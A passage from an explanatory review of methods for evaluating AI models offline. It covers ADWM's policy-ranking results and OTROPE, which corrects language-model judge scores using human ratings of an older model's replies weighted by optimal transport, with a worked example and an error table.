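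Across six comparisons, ADWM's rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was never below 0.67. Weighted importance sampling averaged 0.48 and fitted Q evaluation 0.10. But five of the six comparisons included only five policies each, all versions of one agent with different amounts of randomness. A random ranking of five policies has a 1 in 24 chance of a correlation of at least 0.90. Weighted importance sampling scored 0.90 or more in three comparisons, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties caused by rounding extremely small numbers. ADWM's correlation was 0.81 in the sixth comparison, which is stronger evidence because it included ten policies from two models.

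The results cover only ranking, so they do not show whether ADWM could predict an agent's success rate. The method also needs access to the new model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to rank candidates offline, then running a small number of live tests on the best candidates or those hardest to tell apart.

### Matching old replies to new ones

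Generating chatbot replies costs much less than having people rate them. A developer can run a new model on thousands of prompts without showing anyone the replies, but may have human ratings only for an older model's replies. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates the rating the new model would receive.

Other language models first judge all the replies, old and new. These judges make mistakes, which the human ratings of the old replies reveal. The estimate is

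average judge score of the new replies + Σ wᵢ × (human rating − judge score of old reply i)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. OTROPE first converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then uses optimal transport to find the weights that make the old replies most closely resemble the new ones, measured by the total distance needed to move one set onto the other. The simplest form matches each new reply to the nearest old one and weights each old reply by the share of new replies matched to it. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that is faster to compute.

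Suppose people rate short replies 0.5 and long ones 0.6, while the judges rate them 0.5 and 0.8. Long replies make up 20% of the old model's output and 80% of the new model's. The new model's true value is 0.58, but the judges' average is 0.74. Subtracting their average error on the old replies, 0.04, still leaves 0.70. OTROPE gives the old long replies 80% of the weight, to match the new model's share, so the correction becomes 0.16 and the estimate is 0.58.

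Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preferences between pairs of replies. The value of a model was the share of comparisons it won. The table shows the average error for three older models, with a majority vote of small judges:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.125 |
| Judges with unweighted correction | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
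| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1), uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

An error of 0.029 could still reverse the order of two similar models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error varied between repetitions by almost as much as its average. OTROPE's lead also shrank with less data. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 800 rated replies, OTROPE's error was 0.083, compared with 0.091 for the doubly robust estimate.

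The method assumes that the judges make similar mistakes on replies with similar embeddings. This may fail when a small difference matters a great deal, such as one wrong digit in a calculation. Liu and colleagues trained their own encoder for ADWM because two observations that differ only by the word "not" can have nearly the same general-purpose embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced OTROPE's embedding with one based on word counts, the error for GPT-4 rose from 0.029 to 0.114, slightly higher than the doubly robust estimate's error.

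Embeddings with many dimensions also require more ratings. In the theoretical bound, the part of the error that depends on the number of rated replies, n, shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the replies vary. With d = 10, halving that part would take about 1,000 times as many ratings. Xiang and colleagues therefore compress the embeddings first, which risks losing detail. They leave multi-turn conversations to future work, and OTROPE currently handles only single replies.
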